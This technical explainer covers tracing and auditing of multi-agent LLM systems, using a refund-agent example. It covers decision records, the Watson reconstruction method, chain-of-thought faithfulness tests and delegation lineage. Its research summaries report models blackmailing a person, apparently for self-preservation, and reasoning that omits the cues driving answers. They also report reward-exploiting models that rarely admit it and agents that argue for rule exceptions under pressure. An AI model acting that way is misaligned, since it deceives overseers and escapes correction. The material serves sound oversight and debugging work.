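- **Evidence cited.** A program can confirm that E2 and E3 were in M4's input and that E2 contains the delivery date. This would catch a citation of a document that M4 never received. It would not establish that the refusal depended on either item.
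- **Options considered.** The harness knows which tools M4 could have called, which limits what M4 could have done. A model that has to fill in this field may list an alternative that played no part in its decision.
- **Choice.** The harness can compare this field with the action. A record with the choice "refuse" followed by a payment call would justify an alert.
- **Why not grant it.** A program could check the arithmetic, since 20 is more than 14, but whether the comparison led to the refusal is a separate matter.

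The decision is wrong even though this record is consistent and every citation in it is real. The record still helps the manager find the mistake, because it gives M3's message as the source of the 14-day limit. If M3 also had to fill in the form, its evidence field would cite the document that the policy search returned, and the harness could add that document's date. The manager could then see that the policy was out of date without reading the whole conversation.

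Teams can also use tool arguments to record an agent's reasons despite Claude Code's restriction on thinking. If a team turns on tool details, the event for a tool's result includes the arguments, so a `reason` argument appears in the telemetry. Claude Code cuts each value at 512 characters and the whole set at about 4,000, which leaves room for a few sentences per field. Its shell tool already has a `description` argument, which Claude Code can log with the command. A description such as "search the refund policy" usually describes what the command does but not why the agent needed it.

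The reason for a permission decision can be recorded without a statement from the model. When Claude Code allows or blocks a tool call, it records whether the decision came from the configuration, a hook or the user. However, the "config" label covers several kinds of rule, and the event does not show which one matched.

### Watson's reconstruction after the fact

If the model generated no chain of thought and the developer did not ask for a rationale, a reason has to be reconstructed from the saved input and output. Rombaut and colleagues designed Watson for this case. They call such models "fast-thinking", and they avoid asking the observed agent for an explanation because the extra instruction could change its behaviour. For M4, Watson would work as follows:

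1. A surrogate, the same model with the same settings, generates a line of reasoning that connects M4's input to the refusal. Some models support fill-in-the-middle, which means writing the missing passage between a given beginning and end, and Watson gives these both the input and the refusal. For other models, it sends M4's input again with an instruction to reason step by step, and it discards any attempt that reaches a different answer, such as granting the refund.
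2. Watson measures which parts of the input influenced the refusal. It splits the input into sentences, lines and code blocks, hides one at a time, and records how much the probabilities of the output tokens change.
3. Another model compares each reconstruction with the ten most and ten least influential parts. It rejects a reconstruction that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the others.
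4. When enough reconstructions have passed (at least ten in the experiments), a further model summarises what they have in common.

Suppose that hiding the subagent's message changes M4's output a lot, while hiding the delivery date barely changes it. A reconstruction based on the subagent's message would pass the check, and one based only on the date would fail. The check tests only which parts of the input the output depends on. The surrogate still invents the steps between those parts and the refusal, though the check constrains what it can invent.

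Rombaut and colleagues tested whether these reconstructions help to correct wrong answers. A second model criticised the agent's answer and wrote a hint, and the agent then tried again with the hint. This critic received the task and the answer in both arms of the experiment, but received Watson's reconstruction in only one. The first test set was three samples of 374 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and psychology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with Watson.

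| Method and measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-middle, one attempt | 59.4 → 58.8 | 59.4 → 61.0 | 60.7 → 63.3 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, best of three | 68.2 → 66.8 | 69.8 → 71.4 | 71.1 → 73.5 |
| Repeated reasoning, one attempt | 63.6 → 61.2 | 63.1 → 66.0 | 66.3 → 67.9 |
| Repeated reasoning, best of three | 70.9 → 73.0 | 71.4 → 74.3 | 74.3 → 77.2 |

Scores rose in nine of the twelve comparisons and fell in three, but no difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.35).

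The second test ran two coding agents on tasks from SWE-bench-lite, a set of 300 reported software problems, and scored whether each agent found the right place in the code. AutoCodeRover succeeded on 71 of 103 tasks without Watson and 75 with it. OpenHands succeeded on 33 of 57 without Watson and 34 with it. These differences were not significant either.

The researchers also followed two failed AutoCodeRover runs by hand. In one, the reconstructions repeatedly mentioned a test file, although the fault was elsewhere. After a developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, the agent found the right file. In the other, the reconstructions never mentioned a method that the bug report named as the place to fix, and the agent found the right file after a hint to focus on that method. The reconstructions may have helped the developer notice what the agent had neglected. But both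 hints revealed something about the answer, and the researchers did not compare these results with those of a developer who had only the bug report and the agent's wrong answer.

In a last experiment, Rombaut and colleagues compared Watson's reasoning with a model's own. They ran Qwen3-8B on 374 questions twice, with its thinking mode on and off, and applied Watson to the run with thinking mode off. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions. A judging model found that Watson's reasoning and the native reasoning followed the same logic for 212 of these and different logic for the other 95. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that Watson may be more accurate in some of the 95, since native reasoning can be inaccurate too. The experiment can't settle this, because neither text is known to be a correct account and the two describe different runs.

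These results support using Watson to generate hypotheses for debugging, but they don't yet show that it improves automatic repair. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards. The fill-in-the-middle tests used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only OpenAI model that explicitly supported the technique.

### The cost in tokens, storage and privacy

Saving a chain of thought that the model generates anyway doesn't add to the tokens billed, but generating it can be expensive. In OpenAI's example of a usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. If M4 had generated 1,024 reasoning tokens in addition to its 200-token reply, it would have cost about $0.022 instead of $0.012 at the prices used earlier, whether or not the shop could read the reasoning.

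A decision record adds tokens. If each of the four model calls in the refund writes a 120-token record, the extra output costs $0.0048. If M1's record stays in M4's input and M2's in M3's, the extra input costs about $0.0005. Together, these make the run about 13 per cent more expensive. If M4 writes its record before the message, the customer also waits longer for the first words.

Reconstruction costs far more per step, so it makes sense only for selected steps. Rombaut and colleagues propose offering it on request within observability platforms. If M4's 5,000-token input contains 200 sentences, hiding them one at a time takes 200 reruns. Without caching, these would cost about $2.40, roughly 200 times as much as M4 itself. The reconstructions and the judging model's calls add to that cost. Watson works from saved data, so none of this delays the original run.

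The storage needed depends on which kind of text a team keeps. A 120-token record takes roughly half a kilobyte, and a 10,000-token chain of thought takes about 40 kilobytes. Encrypted copies also take space, and the team can't search them, but the harness needs them to resume a conversation. They may also stop working if anything before them changes. For affected accounts, Anthropic returns an error when the system prompt, tools or messages before a thinking block have been modified. The developer can remove the block so that the request succeeds, but the model then continues without that reasoning. This limits experiments that rerun a saved conversation with one message changed.

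Filtering private details out of an agent's recorded input may not remove them from its reasoning text. A shop might remove the order record from its traces but still store a chain of thought that repeats the customer's name, purchase and complaint. A decision record that cites E2 by its label can avoid copying those details from the shop's database, although free-text fields such as the goal still need checking.

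### Whether asking for a reason changes the decision

A model generates its output in order, so a recorded reason can affect a choice only if it comes before that choice. If the record puts the evidence and options first, the model reads them as it generates the choice. If the choice comes first, the reason explains a decision already made. Either way, a reason that stays in the conversation can influence later steps.

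Experiments on step-by-step reasoning show that the effect can be large. Rombaut and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that prompting models to explain their reasoning reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent compared with direct answers. The tasks called for intuition or common sense, so the figure does not apply to agents in general. Rombaut and colleagues also cite Su and colleagues, who trained a model to switch between fast and slow modes and got substantially different outputs from the two. Neither result concerns a short justification in a tool argument, which could have a smaller or opposite effect.

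The format of a request can also affect what an agent does. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking turned off, may skip a tool call it needs if the developer also asks for JSON output. If a team asked such an agent for a JSON record of its decisions, the agent could therefore skip a policy search that the record was meant to document. On models that accept forced tool use, forcing a call also makes the response begin with that call and contain no thinking block.

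The shop can measure the effect on its own agent by running past refund requests with and without the record. Because a model's output varies between runs, each request needs several runs under both conditions. The comparison should cover tool calls as well as decisions, since an agent that skips the policy search may still happen to make the right decision.

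## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

M4's decision record gives the 14-day limit as the reason for refusing the refund. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it matches what determined the output. You can't tell how faithful M4's reason is by reading the record, so researchers change something in the model's input or reasoning, measure the effect, and compare it with what the model wrote.

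### A cue test on the refund agent

The most common test uses a cue, a piece of information that should not decide the answer. The tester runs each case without the cue and then with it, and selects the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue favours. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the cue:

```
faithfulness score  =  changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue
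                       ÷  all answers that changed to the one the cue favours
```

Suppose the shop takes 200 old requests that M4 grants and adds a line to each: "The last person to look at this thought we should refuse." M4 now refuses 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the line in 10. The score is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. In the other 30 cases the reasoning gives another reason, such as the condition of the goods, although M4 would have granted the request without the added line.

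Some of those changes may be due to chance. If the shop reruns the 200 requests without the line and M4 still refuses 8, then the cue probably didn't cause about 8 of the 40 refusals, so we wouldn't expect it to appear in the reasoning for them. The score for the remaining 32 would be about 31 per cent.

The test covers only the influences that someone thought to plant. Even with a perfect score, the shop would not know whether M4 would report that it had misread a delivery date. A mention is also weak evidence of reliance, since the reasoning can note the planted line and then argue from something else. A missing mention does not make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that scoring every omission as unfaithful assumes that a model's computation can be written out cleanly as a step-by-step narrative.

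### From 25 to 90 per cent

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports its main results. The six kinds of cue were a user's or expert's opinion, consistency with an earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, code that revealed how the question would be graded, and a message offering the answer through unauthorised access. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

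The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a chain's length is not evidence that it gives the real reasons. Further training that rewarded correct answers made models mention the cues modestly more often, then stopped helping. When training instead taught models to exploit the cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

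Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They mentioned consistency cues least often (35.5 per cent), followed by cues that gave a user's opinion (53.9 per cent). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A team therefore can't apply a rate measured on one model to another.

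Any such rate depends partly on how mentions are identified. In related work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A rougher keyword count in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A trace that stores the final answer but not the thinking would miss most of these acknowledgements.

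### Cues that arrive in a tool result

None of those questions involved a tool, whereas the refund agent got its wrong rule from one. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if information comes in the user's message or in a tool's result. They asked 15 open-weight models about issues such as a local vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's leanings in the same words both ways. Some versions stated the preference outright, while others were emails or notes from which the model had to infer it.

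The researchers set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They also calculated how often a cue had an unreported effect:

```
unreported use  =  share of answers that follow the cue
                   ×  (1 − share of those whose reasoning reports the decision)
```

If the 10 mentions in the refund test count as reported decisions, the rate of unreported use is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 30 of the 200 requests. This rate is useful alongside the faithfulness score because a model that rarely follows cues can score poorly on faithfulness and still do little harm.

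All 15 models reported the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unreported use was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages. Stating the preference outright raised reporting for both.

Instructions did little to fix this. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap between the two routes narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often failed to report using information from user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in either direction.

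The experiment has two limits for anyone tracing agents. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the cue, so the cue probably changed the answer, but this is not certain. They also wrote the tool call themselves and let the model continue from its result, so the figures cover how a model uses a tool's output but not why it would have called the tool.

### Why the agent called that tool

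A false explanation can do more harm when it accompanies a tool call than when it accompanies a multiple-choice answer. A tool call can pay out money or delete a file, and a person may read only the stated reason before clicking "allow".

Agents can learn to call tools for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. The training rewarded correct final answers. In one version, every factual question began with a line naming a web index as its source. The line gave no information about whether a search was necessary. When the researchers put it in front of school mathematics problems, the trained agent's search rate was 40.1 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent without it.

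Accuracy on those problems was 83.0 per cent with the line and 84.4 per cent without, so a check of final answers would hardly have revealed the habit. Similar cues for running code had little effect on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the agent had learned to search well but had improved little at mathematics. A penalty for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary removed the effect.

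The wording of a tool's description can also affect which tool a model chooses. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools. Adding praise such as "world-class" to one description made the models choose that tool about 43 percentage points more often. When the two descriptions were identical, the models chose the tool listed first about 72 percentage points more often than the other. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the tool listed second.

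These measurements count tool calls, so they show that a line of metadata, a compliment or a place in a list can determine which tool an agent calls, but not how often the agent would acknowledge that influence. To find out, the shop could apply the cue formula to its own agent by adding praise to one tool's description, selecting the requests in which the agent switches to that tool, and counting how many `reason` fields mention the praise. A reason such as "this tool best fits the request" would sound sensible for all of those requests.

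Decoy tools offer a simpler check. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) adds a tool that differs from the right one in a single property. For the policy search, the decoy could have a similar name and the same parameters but be described as returning an archived copy. If M2 calls the decoy and gives "get the current refund policy" as its reason, the shop knows the choice did not depend on that part of the description.

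A tester can also check a stated reason by withholding the evidence for it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents may still take an action when testers withhold the decisive evidence for it. The agents responded more when a requester contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was missing. If M4 cites the policy document when it refuses a request, but also refuses without the document, the document did not determine the refusal.

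### Changing sentences in the reasoning

A second family of tests changes the model's reasoning while keeping the input the same. The tester can delete or edit a sentence. In another method, called resampling, the tester cuts the reasoning off just before the sentence and has the model continue from there many times. If the outcomes with and without the sentence barely differ, the sentence had little influence.

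In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which some models blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 continuations for each sentence. A model often restates a deleted idea a few lines later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain.

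Their measure of a sentence's influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes without the sentence and the outcomes with it, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For a decision with only two outcomes, if removing the sentence lowers the blackmail rate from 90 to 88 per cent, the divergence is about 0.002. If the rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent, it is about 0.51. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" scored between about 0.001 and 0.003, and sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

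Someone reading those chains would probably have concluded that the motive was self-preservation. The experiment gives little support for that reading but does not rule it out, because removing a sentence about survival does not remove whatever in the model made blackmail likely.

The result depends on how the tester changes the text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the blackmail rate hardly moved. When they instead used sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point, some kinds of sentence cut the rate by up to 100 per cent. So when an edit doesn't change the model's behaviour, the reason may only be that the new sentence didn't fit.

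Redundancy can also hide a step's influence. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could often recover the correct answer from the remaining steps after the researchers changed an important one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly no matter which step it restarts from. A low influence score may therefore mean that the model had another way to reach the same answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this kind of measure and found that sentences that plan or backtrack influence the answer more than those that recall facts or carry out calculations.

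Resampling also helps explain how a cue can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues collected chains of thought that a model had written after reading a professor's wrong suggestion but that never mentioned the suggestion. They copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the suggestion and let the model finish. Across 40 questions, the model gave the professor's answer more often as the copied opening got longer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The suggestion had biased many small choices, such as whether to recheck a step, rather than producing a single dishonest sentence that an auditor could have caught.

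For agents, *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one thought with its opposite and rerunning the agent from that point. In a related test, *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models a plausible but wrong rationale for the worse of two actions, using 400 choices from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The original model then chose the worse action 81.75 per cent of the time, compared with 28.25 per cent for a version trained to evaluate actions. Without a written rationale, the trained model's accuracy fell from 86.50 to 80.75 per cent. Its reasoning therefore affected some choices, but the model would have made most of the correct ones without writing any.

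### Tasks that need written working

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning can still be useful evidence despite the cue results. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it generates each token. A cue like "a professor thinks the answer is A" can take effect within that limit, so the model doesn't have to write it down. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and then read them. METR therefore treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which may be an incomplete account of the reasoning but still contain the steps the model could not do without.

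To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics questions that they could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. Guessing was impractical because the answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement to a sum hidden in a programmer's note. METR also had each model work out the clues' answers without written working, to find out which clues required it. The three kinds of clue METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests did not.

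METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. In a separate test, another model read the questions and the reasoning without seeing the clues. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a clue had been used and 96.2 per cent of those in which it had not.

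These strong results depend on how METR defined faithfulness. METR counted a chain as faithful if it contained every major step, even if it misstated where those steps came from. In METR's illustration, a model works through the clue's arithmetic but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. That chain counts as faithful, but it would mislead an auditor asking which document the answer came from. When METR counted chains as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

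The detector's false alarms limit its use on rare events. If one run in 1,000 relied on a forbidden clue, the detector would usually flag it, along with about 38 runs that did not. A person would still have only about 39 transcripts to read instead of 1,000.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) supports the argument that necessary reasoning shows up in the text. In the study, two small models acted as agents that had to archive unlocked files. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been switched but not whether it was now on or off, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the locking rule in 1.4 to 2.3 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it wrote out its reasoning at each step, and in 22.8 per cent when it did not. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 3.4 to 4.8 per cent with written reasoning and 15.2 per cent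 without.

The benefit came from the content of the reasoning. An equal length of dots did not give the same benefit, and neither did an accurate table of the locks. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on the replacement, even though its own history contradicted it. The reasoning text therefore helped determine the agent's action in this task.

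Old reasoning was a poorer guide. In 75 cases, the agent's earlier notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and the agent then received a message that the file's lock had been switched. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the newly locked file 31 times with the old notes in its prompt and 10 times without them. A rationale recorded at one step may therefore not explain the action at the next, even if it was correct when recorded.

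How far METR's argument applies to an ordinary agent depends on how hard each decision is for its model. A model can compare 20 days with 14, or pick the first tool in a list, without writing out its reasoning, so the argument gives the manager little assurance that the reason stated for M4's refusal is the real one. It would give more assurance about an agent that spent an hour planning a data migration, because later steps in such a plan depend on results the model had to write down.

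A more capable model can do more before it writes anything, and a change in design can have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that the reasoning steps became completely opaque. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that September, acknowledged that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

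### Summaries and explanations written afterwards

Teams that use hosted models often have only a summary of the reasoning, and summarising can introduce further differences between the stated reasons and the real ones. If the reasoning mentions a cue in 25 per cent of the relevant cases and the summariser keeps four in five of those mentions, only 20 per cent of the summaries will mention it. Teams can run the cue test on summaries, because it requires only the returned text, but they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left the cue out. They can't run tests that edit individual sentences of the reasoning, because those require the raw reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an altered copy.

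Asking the agent to explain itself later may be worse. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open-weight models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason for leaving out an obvious item into the model's own reasoning. Some reasons were absurd ("I hate human") and others were plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). The obvious item appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists without an inserted reason and in 7 to 44 per cent with one, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

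The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The table gives the share of replies that named the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other replies often gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they applied a strict definition of disclosure. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be especially low, since the follow-up questions appear to include runs in which the model ignored the inserted reason and kept the item. Training may also discourage a model from repeating a statement of hatred, which would affect the first column more than the second. Even so, for two of the three models, most explanations left out a plausible reason that had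 just appeared in the model's reasoning.

When someone asks an agent to explain an action, it may no longer have its earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard prompt format for Qwen3 removes that reasoning from later turns. If the manager asks such an agent why it refused the refund, it generates a new answer from the visible conversation, much as an outsider would guess.

An outside model that reconstructs an agent's reasons tends to make sense of whatever happened. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a test for this tendency, which gives an outside model 20 actions by an agent that adjusts electricity generation. Each action is in the wrong direction for the coming change in demand, but the test presents it as a deliberate choice. An explanation that defends such an action as correct is a rationalisation.

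Watson, the reconstruction method that hides parts of the input one at a time, partly guards against this. If the added line in the refund test had a strong effect, hiding it would change M4's output, and Watson should reject a reconstruction that ignored the line. In that respect, Watson's account could be better than M4's own.

### Using a stored rationale

Some uses of a rationale don't depend on its being faithful. One is to compare what the agent announced with what it did. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) gives a rubric for this, which flags four mismatches:

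- the agent announced one tool and called another
- it called the right tool with different parameters
- it announced a call and never made it
- it made a call that neither its stated intent nor the earlier conversation explains

A program can check most records for these and pass the exceptions to a person.

A rationale can also help a reviewer judge whether a decision was justified. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it, noting that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Sometimes an agent also gives a sound argument for a decision that something else caused. If the shop must tell a customer which rule entitles it to refuse, it needs a valid justification and can check the one in M4's record against the current policy. Here the check fails, so the shop can reverse the refusal without knowing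 what caused it.

A rationale gives an engineer who is debugging an agent a list of possible causes to test. M4's record cites the subagent's message, so the engineer would start by changing that message and running M4 again. The list may be incomplete, and it may be least reliable when it matters most. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes how agents under pressure to finish a task shift from citing the rules to arguing for exceptions to them, while their explanations remain fluent and plausible.

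A stored rationale cannot prove that the stated reason produced the action, so one that mentions nothing improper does not rule out an improper cause. An incriminating sentence deserves investigation, but the blackmail experiments show that it too may have had little effect. Suppose a customer claims that M4 refused the refund because of a previous employee's remark, and the record cites only the 14-day limit. The shop can show that M4 cited the limit at the time. To answer the claim, it would have to run M4 repeatedly on the same input, with and without the remark, and compare how often it refuses.

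## Which agent started which

M4's decision record cites a message from a subagent. To trace the wrong rule back to its source, an engineer has to know which agent wrote that message and what started that agent. Software can record this without asking any agent, because a program has to start each one. The delegation lineage is the record of which agent started which, down the whole chain. It is easy to keep when all the agents run in one program and harder when they run in several.

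### The refund's identifiers in one process

A running harness keeps the identifier of the current operation in memory and copies it into the parent field of each new span. For the refund, this produces the records below, which use invented identifiers shortened to their last four characters.

```
span                           span ID   parent ID
support agent (root)           0001      none
├─ M1                          0002      0001
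├─ order lookup                0003      0001
├─ policy-checking subagent    0004      0001
│  ├─ M2                       0005      0004
│  ├─ policy search            0006      0004
│  └─ M3                       0007      0004
└─ M4                          0008      0001
```

All eight spans also share one trace identifier. To find which agent started the work that includes M3, a program looks up M3's parent (0004, the subagent) and then the subagent's parent (0001, the support agent). If the subagent had started another agent to translate the policy, tracing the translator's work back to the support agent would take one more step. The parent fields identify the agent that delegated the work but not the model call that produced the request. M1 produced the request for the subagent but ended before the subagent began, so both are children of the root.

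The order lookup and the subagent run at the same time, so the harness has to track the current operation separately for each branch. If it tracked only one operation for both, M2 could be recorded under the order lookup. Claude Code had a related fault in runs started by another traced program. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.214 some events, such as those from a permission prompt, carried the calling program's identifiers instead of the current span's.

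### The policy checker as a separate service

Suppose the shop moves the policy checker to a service on another machine. The two programs share no memory, so the support agent has to send the identifiers with its request. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, named after the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes it. Its main field, `traceparent`, is a single line with four parts, which DZone lists as a version, a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte parent span identifier and a set of flags. The policy checker reads the line, opens a span with the same trace identifier and enters the caller's span as the parent:

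```
SUPPORT AGENT'S PROCESS
support agent (root)           0001      none
├─ M1                          0002      0001
├─ order lookup                0003      0001
├─ call to policy checker      0004      0001
└─ M4                          0008      0001

SENT WITH THE REQUEST
traceparent: 00-5b1e0c7a94d2483fb6a7c3e81f20d9a4-9c4e17d05ab20004-01

POLICY CHECKER'S SERVICE
request from support agent     0009      0004
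├─ M2                          0005      0009
├─ policy search               0006      0009
└─ M3                          0007      0009
```

The tree now has nine spans, because the call has one at each end. The monitoring system joins the two programs' spans by their identifiers, so a wrong clock doesn't break the link, although it can make the service appear to start before it was called. The flag 01 at the end means the caller is recording the trace, so the service can keep its half too.

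Two optional fields can accompany `traceparent`. The `tracestate` field holds data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage` holds named values that the application chooses, such as a customer number.

OpenTelemetry uses a span's "kind" to record whether an agent runs in the same process as its caller. It recommends `CLIENT` for an agent that usually runs in a different process and allows `INTERNAL` for one in the same process. An agent's `CLIENT` span with no child spans therefore suggests that the spans from the agent's own process are missing.

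That happens when the service ignores the line and starts a new trace. The support agent's trace then has a four-second call with nothing under it, while another trace has M2, the policy search and M3 but no caller. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, describes the same outcome for ordinary web services, where a request appears as one connected trace or as unrelated pieces depending only on whether the context was passed along. An engineer could match the two traces by time if the shop handled one refund a minute, but not if it handled fifty at once.

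The format also includes no proof of where a request came from. Any program that can send requests to the policy checker can put any trace identifier in them, so the parent field records whatever the caller supplied, whether or not it is correct.

### Operations with more than one source

A span can have only one parent, but some operations have several sources. Suppose an agent reviews the day's 20 refused refunds in one nightly batch. Making the review a child of one refund would leave out the other 19. A span can instead have many span links, which are references to other spans in the same trace or a different one. The review would get its own trace, with a link to each of the 20 refunds.

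Links could also connect M4 to the subagent, which the refund tree shows only as its sibling. The harness put the order record and the subagent's message into M4's input, so it could add a link from M4 to the span that produced each one. In Wang and colleagues' terms, these links would record what M4 used, but not what it depended on.

When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, it sends a `traceparent` header with each model request. The API returns its own header, which Claude Code stores as a span link from the request on the developer's machine to the trace on Anthropic's servers.

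### What Claude Code passes on and what it ignores

Anthropic says the full delegation chain within Claude Code forms one trace. Tracing is more complicated when Claude Code starts another program or another program starts Claude Code.

Shell commands receive the context in an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. If the policy search were an instrumented script, it could use this variable to place its spans under the execution of the command that ran it. The developer would have to set the address for sending those spans in the command, because Claude Code does not pass its own telemetry settings to the programs it starts.

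Claude Code also sends the context to MCP servers that it reaches over HTTP. By default, it stops passing on the context when model requests go through a company's own gateway, because some gateways reject headers they don't recognise. It also stops setting the variable for shell commands, so the company can lose the link to its scripts. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` restores both the headers and the variable.

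Whether Claude Code accepts trace context from its caller depends on how the session started. The Agent SDK passes on the calling program's context automatically, and Claude Code also reads that context when a script starts it with `-p`. The agent's spans then become children of the caller's spans. Events in these sessions also carry the trace and span identifiers, even when trace export is off, so a team that collects only events can still connect an agent's actions to the program that started it.

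Interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts, ignore incoming trace context. Anthropic chose this because build systems and containers can have a value in their environment that has nothing to do with the session. If sessions used that value, ten developers who opened sessions in the same container would all join one unrelated trace. Because the context is ignored, an interactive session's trace has no recorded parent even when an agent opened the session.

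Some groups of agents also share an identifier. In a Claude Code workflow, a script starts several agents, which may start more. Since version 2.1.202, Claude Code has added a run identifier beginning with `wf_` to the events for these agents' model requests and tool results. A reader can filter by this identifier to collect the whole workflow's activity, but still needs the parent fields to see which agent started which.

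### OpenAI's Agents SDK, Strands Agents and Splunk

Sentry's integration for OpenAI's Agents SDK records agent invocations as nested spans, so a reader can see which agent called which. Sentry's *When agents orchestrate agents, who's watching?* argues that the trace identifier should follow a task through every handoff. It also argues that a flat list of spans under one parent is less useful because it hides which agent in the middle of the chain introduced an error.

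Sentry also says that a trace shows when more than one parent invokes the same agent. Since a span has only one parent, each invocation must have its own span, and a reader has to notice that the spans share an agent name. The integration captures prompts and responses by default, so a team that installs it to trace which agent started which will also store customers' messages unless it turns that capture off.

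Strands Agents, an agent framework, has a function that copies the current trace context into the metadata of each request to an MCP server. Version 2 of the `mcp` package does this itself. The same agent code can therefore produce connected or disconnected traces, depending on the installed versions.

The monitoring company Splunk concentrates on agents that call each other through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common standard for sending tasks from one agent to another. Splunk adds instrumentation that puts the agents' model calls, tool use and handoffs in a single trace.

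| Tool | Lineage inside one program | Context between programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Claude Agent SDK | Subagents nest under the tool call that started them | Sent to shell commands, HTTP tool servers and Anthropic's API; accepted except in interactive sessions |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK, recorded by Sentry | Agent invocations appear as nested spans | Not documented for this integration |
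| Strands Agents | Not documented | Sent to MCP servers |
| Splunk | Model calls and tools appear in the agents' shared trace | Joined across A2A calls |

### Trace context in MCP and A2A

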